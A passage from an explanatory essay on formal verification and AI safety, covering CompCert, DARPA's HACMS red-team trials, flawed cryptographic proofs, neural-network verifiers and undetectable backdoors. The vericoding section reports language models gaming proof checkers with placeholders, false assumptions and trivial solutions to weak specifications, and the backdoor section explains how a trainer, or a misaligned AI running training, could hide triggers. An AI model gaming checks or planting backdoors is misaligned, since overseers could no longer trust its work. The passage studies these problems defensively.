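The theorem doesn't cover programs that go wrong, meaning that they do something the language leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of a list. It also doesn't require the compiler to succeed. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would count as verified, "although useless". Such a compiler resembles the sorting routine that always returns an empty list, but it is much less dangerous because users would notice within a day. The theorem rules out the error that users can't see, where the compiler reports success but produces the wrong code.

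In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested how much the proof helped. They wrote Csmith, a program that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the majority, that compiler probably had a bug. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another. The commercial compilers did both within a few hours.

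CompCert had bugs too. It mistranslated a comparison between −1 and a value that could only be 0 or 1, treating −1 as the larger. This bug and five like it were in the part of the compiler that reads source code, a part Leroy had not verified. CompCert also put −44,432 into a PowerPC instruction with room for only 16 bits, which can't represent anything below −32,768. The proof allowed this because CompCert's mathematical model of the processor did not include the limit. The assembler, which handles the next step, rejected the instruction, so nobody got a faulty program.

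Leroy responded by extending the proof to cover more of the code that reads the source. By early 2011, Csmith could no longer find a case where the development version of CompCert produced wrong code, even after six years of processor time. Yang and colleagues found errors in the optimising stages of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's.

This is about the strongest evidence there is for formal verification, because the testers had no stake in CompCert and tested other compilers the same way. But Csmith's test programs contained no strings, recursion or floating-point arithmetic. Regehr, who took part in the study, later tested CompCert again and wrote that anyone who wanted more confidence in it would have to check that its models of C and of the processor were right, or keep comparing it with other compilers.

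### HACMS: letting the attackers in

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether formally verified software could keep hackers out of real vehicles. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the tests on a quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots.

The programme first gave professional hackers, known as a red team, six weeks with the vehicles, their documents and their source code. The hackers found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and take control of the quadcopter.

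Researchers then replaced the quadcopter's software, writing much of it in a new language that rules out the memory errors hackers commonly exploit. They proved that the quadcopter would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and that it would eventually act on every valid message it received. The red team spent another six weeks trying to break in, again with all the source code, and failed.

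The second round is more relevant to AI. The researchers added a camera program running on Linux, a large, unverified operating system, and used seL4 to separate it from the flight controls. They then gave the red team full control of the Linux side. During one flight, the red team destroyed the camera program, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. The red team also couldn't break out of the Linux side of the helicopter.

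seL4's proof concerns the barrier and assumes nothing about the program behind it. That program could therefore be a trained neural network, and this is the kind of guarantee that *AI Security Priorities* recommends for the software around a model. But a barrier of this kind controls which memory and devices a program can reach. The hospital's AGI would have to be able to send orders to the pharmacy, and seL4 can't tell a good order from a lethal one.

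In the last phase, the researchers added a formally verified geofence, a monitor that overrides the other software if the aircraft tries to leave a permitted area. It still worked when a maintenance worker loaded malware and when a camera arrived with malware already installed. This is closer to what people want from AI safety, because the monitor limits what the aircraft does in the world and not only what its programs can access. The geofence was feasible partly because a permitted area is easy to define with coordinates.

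HACMS tested its vehicles under rules that favored the defenders. For the red team's first attempt on the new quadcopter, it excluded attacks on the hardware and attacks that required physical access. It also assumed throughout that the hardware was correct. An enemy could still have jammed the radio signal. Six weeks without a successful attack doesn't prove that none exists, and the published account comes partly from DARPA itself. Still, the same red team had broken into every vehicle before the work began.

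Fisher and colleagues advise against trying to verify existing code, because the people doing the proof have to work out from the code what its designers intended. It is easier to develop the program and the proof together. This supports the case for designing safety in from the start, but Boeing's engineers didn't have to rewrite all of the helicopter's software. They put new foundations under some of the old software, which Fisher and colleagues compare to strengthening an existing building against earthquakes.

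They also ask why seL4 needed so much more work than CompCert. One reason is that describing a correct kernel takes thousands of lines, compared with a single sentence for a correct compiler. The other is that the parts of a kernel depend on one another, whereas a compiler works in separate stages that can each have their own proof. Both reasons suggest that an AGI would also be hard to verify.

Weaker guarantees take far less work. In 2017, Facebook was using a tool called Infer to check millions of lines of code for only two kinds of error, and it could examine a programmer's latest change in under ten minutes. Proofs as detailed as seL4's had covered programs of up to around 100,000 lines and required people with PhD-level training.

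### How proved systems fail

CompCert's bugs came from unproved code and a faulty model of the processor. Cryptography has a longer record of "provably secure" systems that turned out to be insecure, and MIRI's 2013 post on proof describes several.

In 1979 Michael Rabin published an encryption system with a proof of security. Each user chooses two large prime numbers and publishes their product, n. To encrypt a number, the sender squares it, divides by n and transmits the remainder. Decrypting it means finding a square root of that remainder. Rabin proved that anyone who could do this efficiently could also factor n into the two primes.

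The argument works with small numbers, such as n = 77, which is 7 × 11. The remainder 4 has four square roots: 2, 9, 68 and 75. (The square of 9 is 81, which leaves 4 when divided by 77.) Suppose you have a machine that takes a remainder and returns one of its square roots. You pick 2, square it and give the machine 4. Its answer can't depend on which root you picked, so about half the time it will return 9 or 68. If it returns 9, subtracting 2 gives 7, which divides 77. If it returns 68, subtracting 2 gives 66, which shares the factor 11 with 77. Either way you have factored n. If it returns 2 or 75, you learn nothing and try again with another number.

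Rabin proved that breaking his system is at least as hard as factoring, but nobody has proved that factoring is hard. If somebody finds a fast way to factor, his system will be useless, even though his theorem will still be true. The system's security depends on the assumption that factoring is hard, and people are confident in that assumption because many clever attempts to refute it have failed.

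Soon afterwards, Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of the RSA encryption system, noticed a more immediate problem, which was that an attacker might trick a user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice. In the example above, the user would then take the place of the machine. The attacker sends 4, the user decrypts it and returns 9, and the attacker can work out the user's secret primes. A more active attacker can therefore break the system using the same argument that proves it secure against an eavesdropper. The proof was correct, but its specification left out the possibility that an attacker could get chosen messages decrypted.

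Physical devices give attackers many more opportunities of this kind. A computer uses power and gives off radiation as it decrypts a message, and an attacker who measures either may be able to recover the key. Error messages can also be enough. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of RSA by sending it faulty messages and studying the errors it returned. Cryptographers call methods that rely on measuring a device "side-channel attacks," and the timing attack on Arbital's password machine is one of them.

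Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. In 2007, Boldyreva and colleagues proposed a digital signature scheme called OMS, which they claimed was more secure than its competitors. Two years later, Hwang and colleagues showed that it was easy to break. The proof of one theorem was only four pages long, but it contained an error that nobody had spotted.

A proof checker is meant to catch errors like that one, but it could contain errors too. CRA's *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (2018) discusses the worry that verification only moves our trust from one complicated program to another. The answer is to make the part that must be correct very small. Isabelle, for instance, can write out a proof in full so that a separate, much simpler program can check it again.

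Errors can remain in the code around the proof. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that coordinate computers over a network. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned incorrect results. For example, a verified system still has to send its messages through an ordinary operating system, and the code that connects the two may assume something false about how the operating system behaves.

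Faria (2017) objected on a system safety mailing list that the number of bugs alone was misleading. Fonseca and colleagues had spent more than eight months looking for errors in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and had found none. All 16 bugs were in the specifications, the connecting code or the tools, so some were failures of specification, like the one Rivest discovered. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of course notes on the paper, gives the example of a specification that is unclear about whether the system may carry out the same request twice.

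In CompCert and these three systems, people who searched hard for bugs found them where the proof stopped or relied on a faulty description, and found none in the logic that the machine had checked. Developers therefore continue to test verified software. The seL4 project runs its own tests on the kernel, partly to check code that the proof only assumes to be correct.

### Can AI write the proofs?

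Few people will pay for a proof that costs ten times as much as the program, but AI could lower the cost. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could write a program and prove it correct when given only a formal specification. They call this "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", where a person describes a program in ordinary language and accepts code that may contain bugs.

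Each model received a file containing the specification, with gaps for the program and the proof. It filled in the gaps, and a checker examined the result. If the checker rejected it, the model got the error messages and tried again, up to five times on most tasks. Nine models attempted more than 2,000 tasks in each of three languages.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
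|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

Dafny and Verus both fill in routine proof steps automatically, but Dafny uses a simpler model of the machine. Its numbers have no upper limit, while Verus has to account for the limited numbers in a real computer, which overflow if they get too big. Bursuc and colleagues think this is one reason for the lower rate in Verus, along with faults in translating the tasks and the smaller amount of existing Verus code for models to learn from. They attribute the low figure for Lean mainly to training, because most of the Lean proofs that models had seen were about mathematics, not programs.

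Models were also improving quickly. On an older set of 782 tasks, in which the model had only to complete the proof for an existing program, the best result rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent by the time of the study. (The paper's headline figure of 96 per cent counts every task that any of the models solved, so it isn't comparable with a single model's score.) Progress was even faster in mathematics, where the best score on MiniF2F, a standard collection of formal problems, rose from about 50 per cent in mid-2024 to 99.6 per cent in August 2025.

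These results are a year old, and the models Bursuc and colleagues used are no longer the strongest. The small size of the tasks is a more lasting limitation. Most required a single function, solutions were usually under 100 lines, and longer ones failed more often. seL4 is nearly a hundred times as long as a 100-line solution, and most of the effort in its proof went into showing that every operation preserved properties of the whole kernel, a difficulty that hardly arises with one function. Researchers have started to test larger problems. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses one such benchmark, Dalek Bench, in which a model has to complete or repair Lean proofs from an existing codebase.

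### Trusting the proof without trusting the AI

People can use a proof from an AI that they don't trust at all. Leroy explains why with compilers. Suppose you have an unreliable compiler and a validator, a separate program that checks whether the compiled code behaves the same way as the source code. If you prove that the validator never approves a bad result, and you reject everything it doesn't approve, the combination gives as strong a guarantee as a verified compiler would, even though you have proved nothing about the compiler that does most of the work.

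A proof checker does the same job for proofs written by an AI. If the AI is incompetent, the checker rejects its proofs and you waste some time. If the AI is malicious, it can refuse to help or submit nonsense, but it can't get a false statement past the checker, as long as the checker works and the statement is the one you asked the AI to prove.

Enforcing the last condition takes work. Lean has a command called "sorry" that lets a programmer leave a proof unfinished. Dafny lets the programmer assume something without proving it, and a false assumption can be used to prove anything. A model can also replace the requirement it was given with one that every program meets. Bursuc and colleagues had to block all of these, and based their checks partly on tricks they had caught models using. They also worried that a model might open a comment in one gap and close it in the next, so that the checker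 would ignore the specification in between, but no model did.

Blocking each trick separately is ordinary paranoia. It would be better to keep the original statement where the AI can't alter it and have an independent program confirm that the finished proof establishes that statement without extra assumptions. The AI could then cheat on the proof only by exploiting a fault in the checker, though it could still exploit a fault in the specification.

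Bursuc and colleagues read five randomly chosen solved tasks from each source in each language. In about 9 per cent, the specification was too weak, and in another 15 per cent it was a poor translation of the original. In Verus, for instance, some specifications for arithmetic on very large numbers differed from the Dafny versions they were meant to reproduce. So in roughly a quarter of these successes, the checker had accepted a valid proof that the program did something other than what the task's author wanted. When a specification was weak enough to allow a trivial solution, the models gave one.

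This is the same problem as the empty-list routine in the sorting example, except that a machine is now finding such routines without being asked to. A human programmer given an incomplete specification for a sorting program will usually still write one that sorts, because the programmer knows what sorting is for. A search for any program that passes the checker doesn't favor the intended one, and a simpler program may be easier to prove. Where the specification has a gap, better provers will make this worse because they will find more of the unintended programs that satisfy it.

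Bursuc and colleagues tried giving the model an ordinary description of the task and found no significant improvement on one set of tasks. But they measured how often the checker accepted the result, and the checker tests programs only against the formal specification. A description could have made the programs much closer to what people wanted without changing that score.

Some of the Lean tasks also came with ordinary tests, which Bursuc and colleagues hid from the models and could run on the finished programs. A hidden test can expose a trivial solution that satisfies a weak specification, so testing, which proof was supposed to replace, helps check the specification itself. They also asked a language model to compare each translated specification with its source. It caught some bad translations, but the hand inspection showed that it missed others, and relying on it means trusting an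 AI's judgement again.

The seL4 project gives some idea of how much work would be left for people if an AI wrote the proofs. The abstract specification took about four person-months to write and the proof took 20 person-years, so the AI would remove most of the work. But during the first stage of the proof, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable specification, and about half of these corrected errors in the design or the algorithms. The team found those errors when they tried to prove something and couldn't. If an AI does the proving, it will be the one that runs into the errors, and its developers will have to make sure that it reports them instead of working around them.

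## What can be proved about a trained neural network?

The seL4 proof relied on programmers who could explain what each line of the kernel was for. Nobody can explain a neural network's weights this way, because they come from training. But a network with fixed weights is a very long formula, so a verifier can work out what values the formula can produce without knowing what any of the weights mean.

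### Three ways to bound a small network

A network with two units is enough to show the main methods. It takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and computes

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.

The method that needs the least computation tracks the range of each number through the network. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. So does the second unit's, which means y is at most 2. This bound is sound, meaning that it may be looser than the truth but is never wrong. Here it is too loose to help, because it allows for both units outputting 1 at once. That can't happen, since one unit can output 1 only when x1 is the larger input, and the other only when x2 is.

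The second method splits the problem into cases. If x1 ≥ x2, the second unit outputs zero and y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1. If x1 ≤ x2, the first unit outputs zero and y = x2 − x1, which is also at most 1. Every input belongs to one of these cases, so y never exceeds 1. The inputs 1 and 0 give y = 1, so 1 is the true maximum.

Splitting works because once the sign of a unit's input is fixed, the ReLU becomes linear. The difficulty is that the number of cases can double with each undecided unit, meaning one whose input could be either positive or negative in the region the proof covers. So n undecided units can produce 2^n cases. Ten can produce about a thousand, and 300 can produce about 2 × 10^90.

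A third method replaces each ReLU with a straight line that lies on or above it. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives

y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, so the engineer has the proof without splitting anything. This method, called linear bound propagation, beats the first because it accounts for both units depending on the same inputs.

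Lines don't always give a tight enough bound. Suppose the engineer wants to bound x1 + x2 + y. This sum always equals twice the larger input, so its true maximum is 2. Following the ranges gives a bound of 4, using lines gives 3, and splitting into the same two cases gives 2. The best tools therefore start with lines and split into cases only where the lines' bound is too loose to settle the question. This procedure is called branch and bound.

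### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gave the first convincing demonstration of verification on networks with a practical use. The networks were prototypes for ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another one. The system's designers had stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, and they worried about fitting it into the limited memory of certified aircraft computers. They trained 45 small networks to replace the table, totalling less than three megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLU units, five inputs such as the distance to the other aircraft, and five possible pieces of advice as outputs. Earlier specialised tools had only verified networks with a single layer of 10 to 20 units.

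Katz and colleagues also proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Each input stands for a statement that is true (1) or false (0). The weights are chosen so that one output reaches 1 only if the statements satisfy all the puzzle's conditions, while a second output detects any input that isn't exactly 0 or 1. Proving that the first output never reaches 1 when every input is 0 or 1 then means proving that the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was always fast could solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe no algorithm can do. Any verification method will therefore probably be very slow on some networks, but proof remains possible, whereas Rice's theorem makes it impossible for some general questions about programs.

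The Reluplex algorithm delays splitting units into cases for as long as possible. It searches for an input that would violate the property, treating the number going into each unit and the number coming out as separate quantities. These may violate the ReLU rule during the search, and the algorithm then repairs them. It splits a unit only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that once the algorithm had split about a tenth of the units, the bounds determined which case applied to each of the others.

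One property required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft was distant and much slower than the drone. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours of computing and ran out of time on the other four. It used 1.5 million splits, far fewer than the 2^300 cases that a single network could in theory require.

Some properties were false. In one network, Reluplex found an input on which the advice differed from the original table, and the researchers planned to retrain it. Another property was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft was far away and slow. It failed for 35 networks because they strongly tended to repeat their previous advice. The researchers decided that this behavior was acceptable, so the specification was at fault.

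These proofs also covered only the network's advice, not whether following it prevents collisions. To show that it does, Katz and colleagues suggested combining the proofs with a separate analysis of how the aircraft move.

### How far the tools have got

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 at a competition called VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The verifier has to prove the property or find a counterexample, an input that violates it. It gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one.

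The most recent results are from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The networks in the competition ranged from about 100 parameters (mostly weights) to 138 million.

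The 94 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing which problems were set. Almost a third came from one benchmark whose networks have about 4,000 parameters. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant that never splits a problem into smaller cases, settled 46 per cent of the problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports α,β-CROWN's results on individual benchmarks for the previous year.

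| Benchmark (2025) | Parameters | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu aircraft advice | 13,000 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 87.5% |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 100% |

Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, where some had originally taken days. The table also shows that size is a poor guide to difficulty, since the largest network, VGGNet16, was easier to verify than transformers with less than a thousandth of its parameters. One reason is that some of the VGGNet16 problems allow only one pixel of the image to change, which leaves few units undecided. Another is that the transformer benchmark excludes problems that a simpler method could already prove. Transformers also contain operations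 that are harder to bound than ReLU, such as multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input.

That is a problem for verifying language models, which are mostly transformers. The designers had already cut the competition's transformers to two or three layers and replaced one of their standard components with a simpler one. The largest version of Llama 3, a language model Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, nearly 3,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and over five million times as many as these small transformers. The developers of today's strongest models mostly keep the models' sizes secret.

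A language model is harder to verify than an image classifier, and not only because it has more parameters. A classifier does one calculation on an input of fixed size, while a language model repeats its whole calculation for every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, and each token becomes part of the next input. A proof about a long answer would have to cover thousands of these calculations, and a proof about an agent would also have to cover anything its tools might return.

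### Can the verifier be wrong?

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. The 2025 competition included SoundnessBench, a set of 50 problems in which every property is false and the counterexample is hard to find with standard attacks. A tool called NeuralSAT reported proofs of 12 of these false properties, and another called CORA reported proofs of 18, almost certainly because of bugs. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its team had designed the benchmark, so the comparison between tools isn't neutral.

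AI is now writing verifiers too. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built vibecheck, the 2026 competition's runner-up, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It settled 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than the winner, and Ladner and colleagues record no incorrect answers from it. But the competition accepts a tool's answer that a property holds unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. The organisers eventually want to require tools to write out their proofs so that a proof checker could confirm them.

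Rounding is a more awkward problem. Most verification algorithms treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds every result to a limited number of digits. Rounding can make the answer depend on the order of the steps. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A network adds up thousands of numbers, and different chips may add them in different orders. So a correct proof about the network's formula may not hold when the network runs on a computer.

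Reluplex, the verifier Katz and colleagues published in 2017, used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic was too slow. It checked the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues said these checks increased confidence in the results but didn't guarantee them.

In 2025 the competition's organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored everything twice, once exactly and once allowing an error of one millionth. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, reported that 190 of 200 properties held. α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to 29, so the two tools must have disagreed on at least 19. Under exact scoring, NNV lost no points and came first. With the tolerance, 19 of its answers counted as wrong and its score fell to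 zero.

The 2026 rules are a compromise. A counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly. If its output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool gets its points, but the organisers don't use that counterexample to penalise other tools. Ladner and colleagues admit that for borderline inputs, no answer holds on every implementation.

An engineer can often avoid the problem by proving a slightly stronger property, for example that a dose stays below 9.9 when the real limit is 10. PyRAT, the tool that came third, accounts for rounding in its bounds when it runs on an ordinary processor. But a margin is harder to find in a language model, because a tiny numerical difference can change which token it writes next, and everything after that may differ.

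### What the proofs are about

Most of the competition's problems concern local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x if no small change to x alters its answer. Writing δ for the largest change allowed to any one number in the input, the property is that

if |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ δ for every i, then the network gives x and x′ the same label

This guarantee covers only the inputs near one chosen input. Katz and colleagues tested an ACAS Xu network at five points. At one of them, the network was robust for δ = 0.025 but not for 0.05. At another it was robust even for 0.1, though the proof took four hours, compared with six seconds for 0.01. Robustness also means only that the label stays the same, so if an image classifier mistakes a cat for guacamole, a proof may show that it makes the same mistake for every similar picture.

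Developers can train a network so that robustness is easier to prove. Ladner and colleagues report results for such classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. When the allowed change was 2 of the 255 steps of brightness in each colour, one classifier labelled 83.5 per cent of the test images correctly, and 66 per cent were also proved to keep their correct label under any allowed change. A classifier trained to withstand changes of 8 steps labelled only 57 per cent correctly, with proofs for 35 per cent. Unlike the defences that Carlini broke, these proofs hold against any attacker who stays within the limit, apart from rounding errors. But the classifiers get many more ordinary images wrong as the limit rises, and an attacker can make a change larger than the limit.

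A second kind of property limits the output directly. For example, Collins Aerospace supplied networks that predict how much longer an aircraft component will last. Some of the properties to be checked require the prediction to stay in a certain range whenever the sensor readings are in certain ranges. In 2025, six of the seven tools settled all 62 verification problems for these networks. The dose limit in the hospital pharmacy would be a property of this kind.

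Certificates come closer to describing what a system does over time. A ball rolling in a bowl loses height until it rests at the bottom. A Lyapunov function is a certificate that plays the role of height in other systems. It gives every state a number that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If a controller reduces this number at every step, from every state in some region, the system will settle at the target. Researchers can train one network to control the system and another to act as the Lyapunov function, then use a verifier to prove that the number always falls.

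In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 80 problems of this sort about a simplified drone, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The network had only 275 parameters, and it included a small network trained to imitate how the drone moves, because that was easier to verify than the real equations. If the imitation is inaccurate, the proofs apply to a drone that moves slightly differently from the one those equations describe.

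A safety certificate uses similar reasoning to show that a system never enters a forbidden state. The certificate is a network that marks some states as safe. The verifier has to prove that no marked state is forbidden, and that from any marked state the controller moves only to another marked state. By induction, a system that starts in a marked state never enters a forbidden one. This guarantee is much stronger than robustness around one photograph, because it covers every state within stated limits and has no time limit. But in the competition's examples, the networks have no more than about 4,000 parameters, and two to six numbers describe the whole state of the world, which would be impossible for a hospital.

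One benchmark, safeNLP, sounds much more like alignment. It concerns chatbots that must admit to being machines when a user asks, and medical chatbots that must not give harmful advice. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the benchmark's designers took a sentence, generated variations with the same meaning, and used an existing language model to turn each one into a point described by 30 numbers. They drew the smallest box that contained all these points. A tool has to verify that a small classifier with 128 hidden units gives every point in the box the right label.

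α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these problems, finding proofs for 433 and counterexamples for 647. Even a successful proof leaves a lot out. A user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box. The box also includes many points that don't correspond to any sentence, so some of the counterexamples may be harmless. The proof takes the language model that produced the numbers for granted. It shows that the classifier recognises the question, and says nothing about whether the chatbot will answer it honestly.

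All these properties are statements about a network's numerical inputs and outputs. Values have not been defined in those terms. Telling the user the truth may be a property of a chatbot, but no one knows how to specify which outputs would count as truthful in every possible conversation. Without that specification, a faster verifier would have nothing to check. One hope is that looking inside the network would give a better description of what it is doing.

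### Shorter proofs from understanding

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which computations the parts of a network perform. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross and colleagues, used this kind of understanding to write proofs about a one-layer transformer whose task was to output the largest of a few numbers.

Suppose the network reads four whole numbers, each from 0 to 63. One way to prove its accuracy is to run it on every input. There are 64^4 inputs, or about 17 million, so this is feasible, and it gives an exact result. With ten numbers there would be about 10^18 inputs, and a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^50 possible prompts of only ten tokens. At the other extreme, we can prove without any work that the accuracy is at least zero, but this tells us nothing about the network.

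An explanation of how the network works makes something in between possible. A network like this can give most of its attention to the largest number and then copy that number to the output. A verifier can prove that the first step works by checking that larger numbers always get more attention than smaller ones, with a sufficient margin. That means only 2,016 pairs of different numbers to check, instead of 17 million inputs. The verifier then has to show that the copying is reliable enough given that margin.

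*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general scheme, in which a verifier takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A good proof is short (quick to compute) and its bound is tight (close to the true accuracy). These aims conflict because a short proof ignores detail and has to assume the worst about whatever it ignores, which loosens the bound. A better explanation eases the conflict by showing which details can safely be left out. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding shortens proofs, and that a tighter bound indicates a more faithful explanation.

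This gives interpretability researchers a much-needed way to test their explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that several mechanisms can explain the same behaviour and all fit the evidence. Someone who has misunderstood the network can still give a plausible explanation of it, but probably can't turn that explanation into a short proof with a tight bound.

The method has been hard to extend. Gross and colleagues couldn't do much to shorten the part of the proof about copying, even in this tiny network. *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to networks that had learned to combine reorderings of five objects. That task has only 14,400 possible inputs, so checking them all is easy. The proof ran about three times as fast as checking every input, and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent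 of the networks trained.

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. An explanation accounts for most of what the weights do but leaves small errors with no pattern anyone can describe. Suppose there are 100 such errors, and each can shift the result by 0.01 in either direction. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. But a proof has to allow for all of them pointing the same way, which gives a total of 1. In a deeper network, the errors of one layer feed into the next, and the proven bound soon becomes useless.

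Fully explaining a large network would not be enough to prove that it has the right values. These proofs are about accuracy, so they require a definition of the right answer. That is easy to give when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that interpretability methods don't directly address how to specify what an aligned system should do.

### Estimates instead of proofs

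Gross and colleagues suggest dealing with structureless errors by estimating what typically happens instead of the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has worked on this idea since 2022, calling it heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument estimates a network's behaviour from its weights by treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection between them.

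The two-unit network shows both the appeal and the risk. If x1 and x2 are independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true average of y is 1/3. We can estimate this average without running the network by treating x1 − x2 as if it followed a bell curve with the correct average (0) and variance (1/6). This takes one line of arithmetic and gives 0.326, about 2 per cent below the true average.

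The two units are never active at the same time, because one unit's input is the negative of the other's. A heuristic argument that treats them as unrelated would estimate that both are active a quarter of the time, since each is active half the time. Once someone notices how the inputs are related, the argument can be revised and the estimate drops to zero. A proof never needs this kind of correction, but a heuristic argument can give a useful estimate where a proof gives a bound too loose to be useful, or no bound at all.

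ARC would like to use such estimates for disasters too rare to appear in testing. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried several methods on small transformers in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). Searching for inputs that cause the rare output gave better estimates than extrapolating from the network's internal numbers, and both did better than random testing. The result is useful, but the search method is a cleverer form of testing, and extrapolation is closer to what ARC hopes for.

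Progress on understanding networks has been slow. In January 2026 ARC published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks that it offered as open problems in explanation. Each has fewer than 1,500 parameters, which is about a ninth of the number in one ACAS Xu network.

The assumption that quantities are unrelated is also least reliable in the cases that would most worry a security engineer. Small errors cancel if nothing has arranged them. But if training or a person has selected weights for an effect that depends on the errors reinforcing each other, an estimate that assumes they cancel will miss that effect. ARC argues that the search that produced the hidden structure should also make it possible to find an explanation for it. Whether this is true in general is an open question, and a result in cryptography limits how optimistic anyone can be about inspecting a finished network.

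### Backdoors that inspection can't find

A backdoor makes a network behave normally except when an input carries a secret trigger. Suppose a bank pays an outside company to train a network that decides who gets a loan. The company could plant a backdoor that lets anyone who knows the trigger get a loan. The bank wants to inspect the network before using it.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, proves that inspection can fail to reveal a backdoor. If an inspector can only run the network on inputs of their choice, a dishonest trainer can put an undetectable backdoor into any model. For certain learning methods, the backdoor is undetectable even to an inspector who has everything, including the weights and the training data. In those cases, the trainer only needs to alter the random numbers that the training algorithm uses,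 not the data or the algorithm itself.

"Undetectable" here means that a bank could find the trigger with unlimited computing power, but not with any practical amount. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions that, like the one behind Rabin's encryption system, are widely believed but unproved. The stronger result also covers only methods that learn from randomly generated features, and these methods are much simpler than the training of a large language model. Goldwasser and colleagues call this result a powerful proof of concept.

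Verification is NP-complete, but the hard networks could still be so rare that nobody will encounter them. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a person can produce hard cases on purpose, so an inspector's failure to find a backdoor is very little evidence that there isn't one.

A successful proof is still valid, however. If a verifier proves that no change within some limit affects a decision, then no trigger within that limit can affect it either, whoever trained the network. The bank could therefore refuse any network that doesn't come with such a proof and leave the trainer to supply one. This is the same arrangement as with an untrusted AI that writes proofs for a trusted checker. It works only for triggers that the specification covers and networks small enough to verify.

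Another defence is to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and three colleagues showed in 2025 that this is possible for some kinds of task. In Yudkowsky's terms this is deep security, because the defender doesn't need to know whether a backdoor is there. The threat may also be narrower in practice. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted by corrupting the training data don't have the protection of cryptography.

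The theorem assumes that someone who understands cryptography is trying to deceive the inspector, so it gives no reason to think that ordinary training by gradient descent hides bad behaviour this well. But companies increasingly use AI systems to help build their successors, and a misaligned system with control of a training run would be in the same position as the dishonest company. Its developers couldn't rely on examining the finished weights and would have to control the training itself, including the source of its random numbers.

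## Can human values be written as a formal specification?

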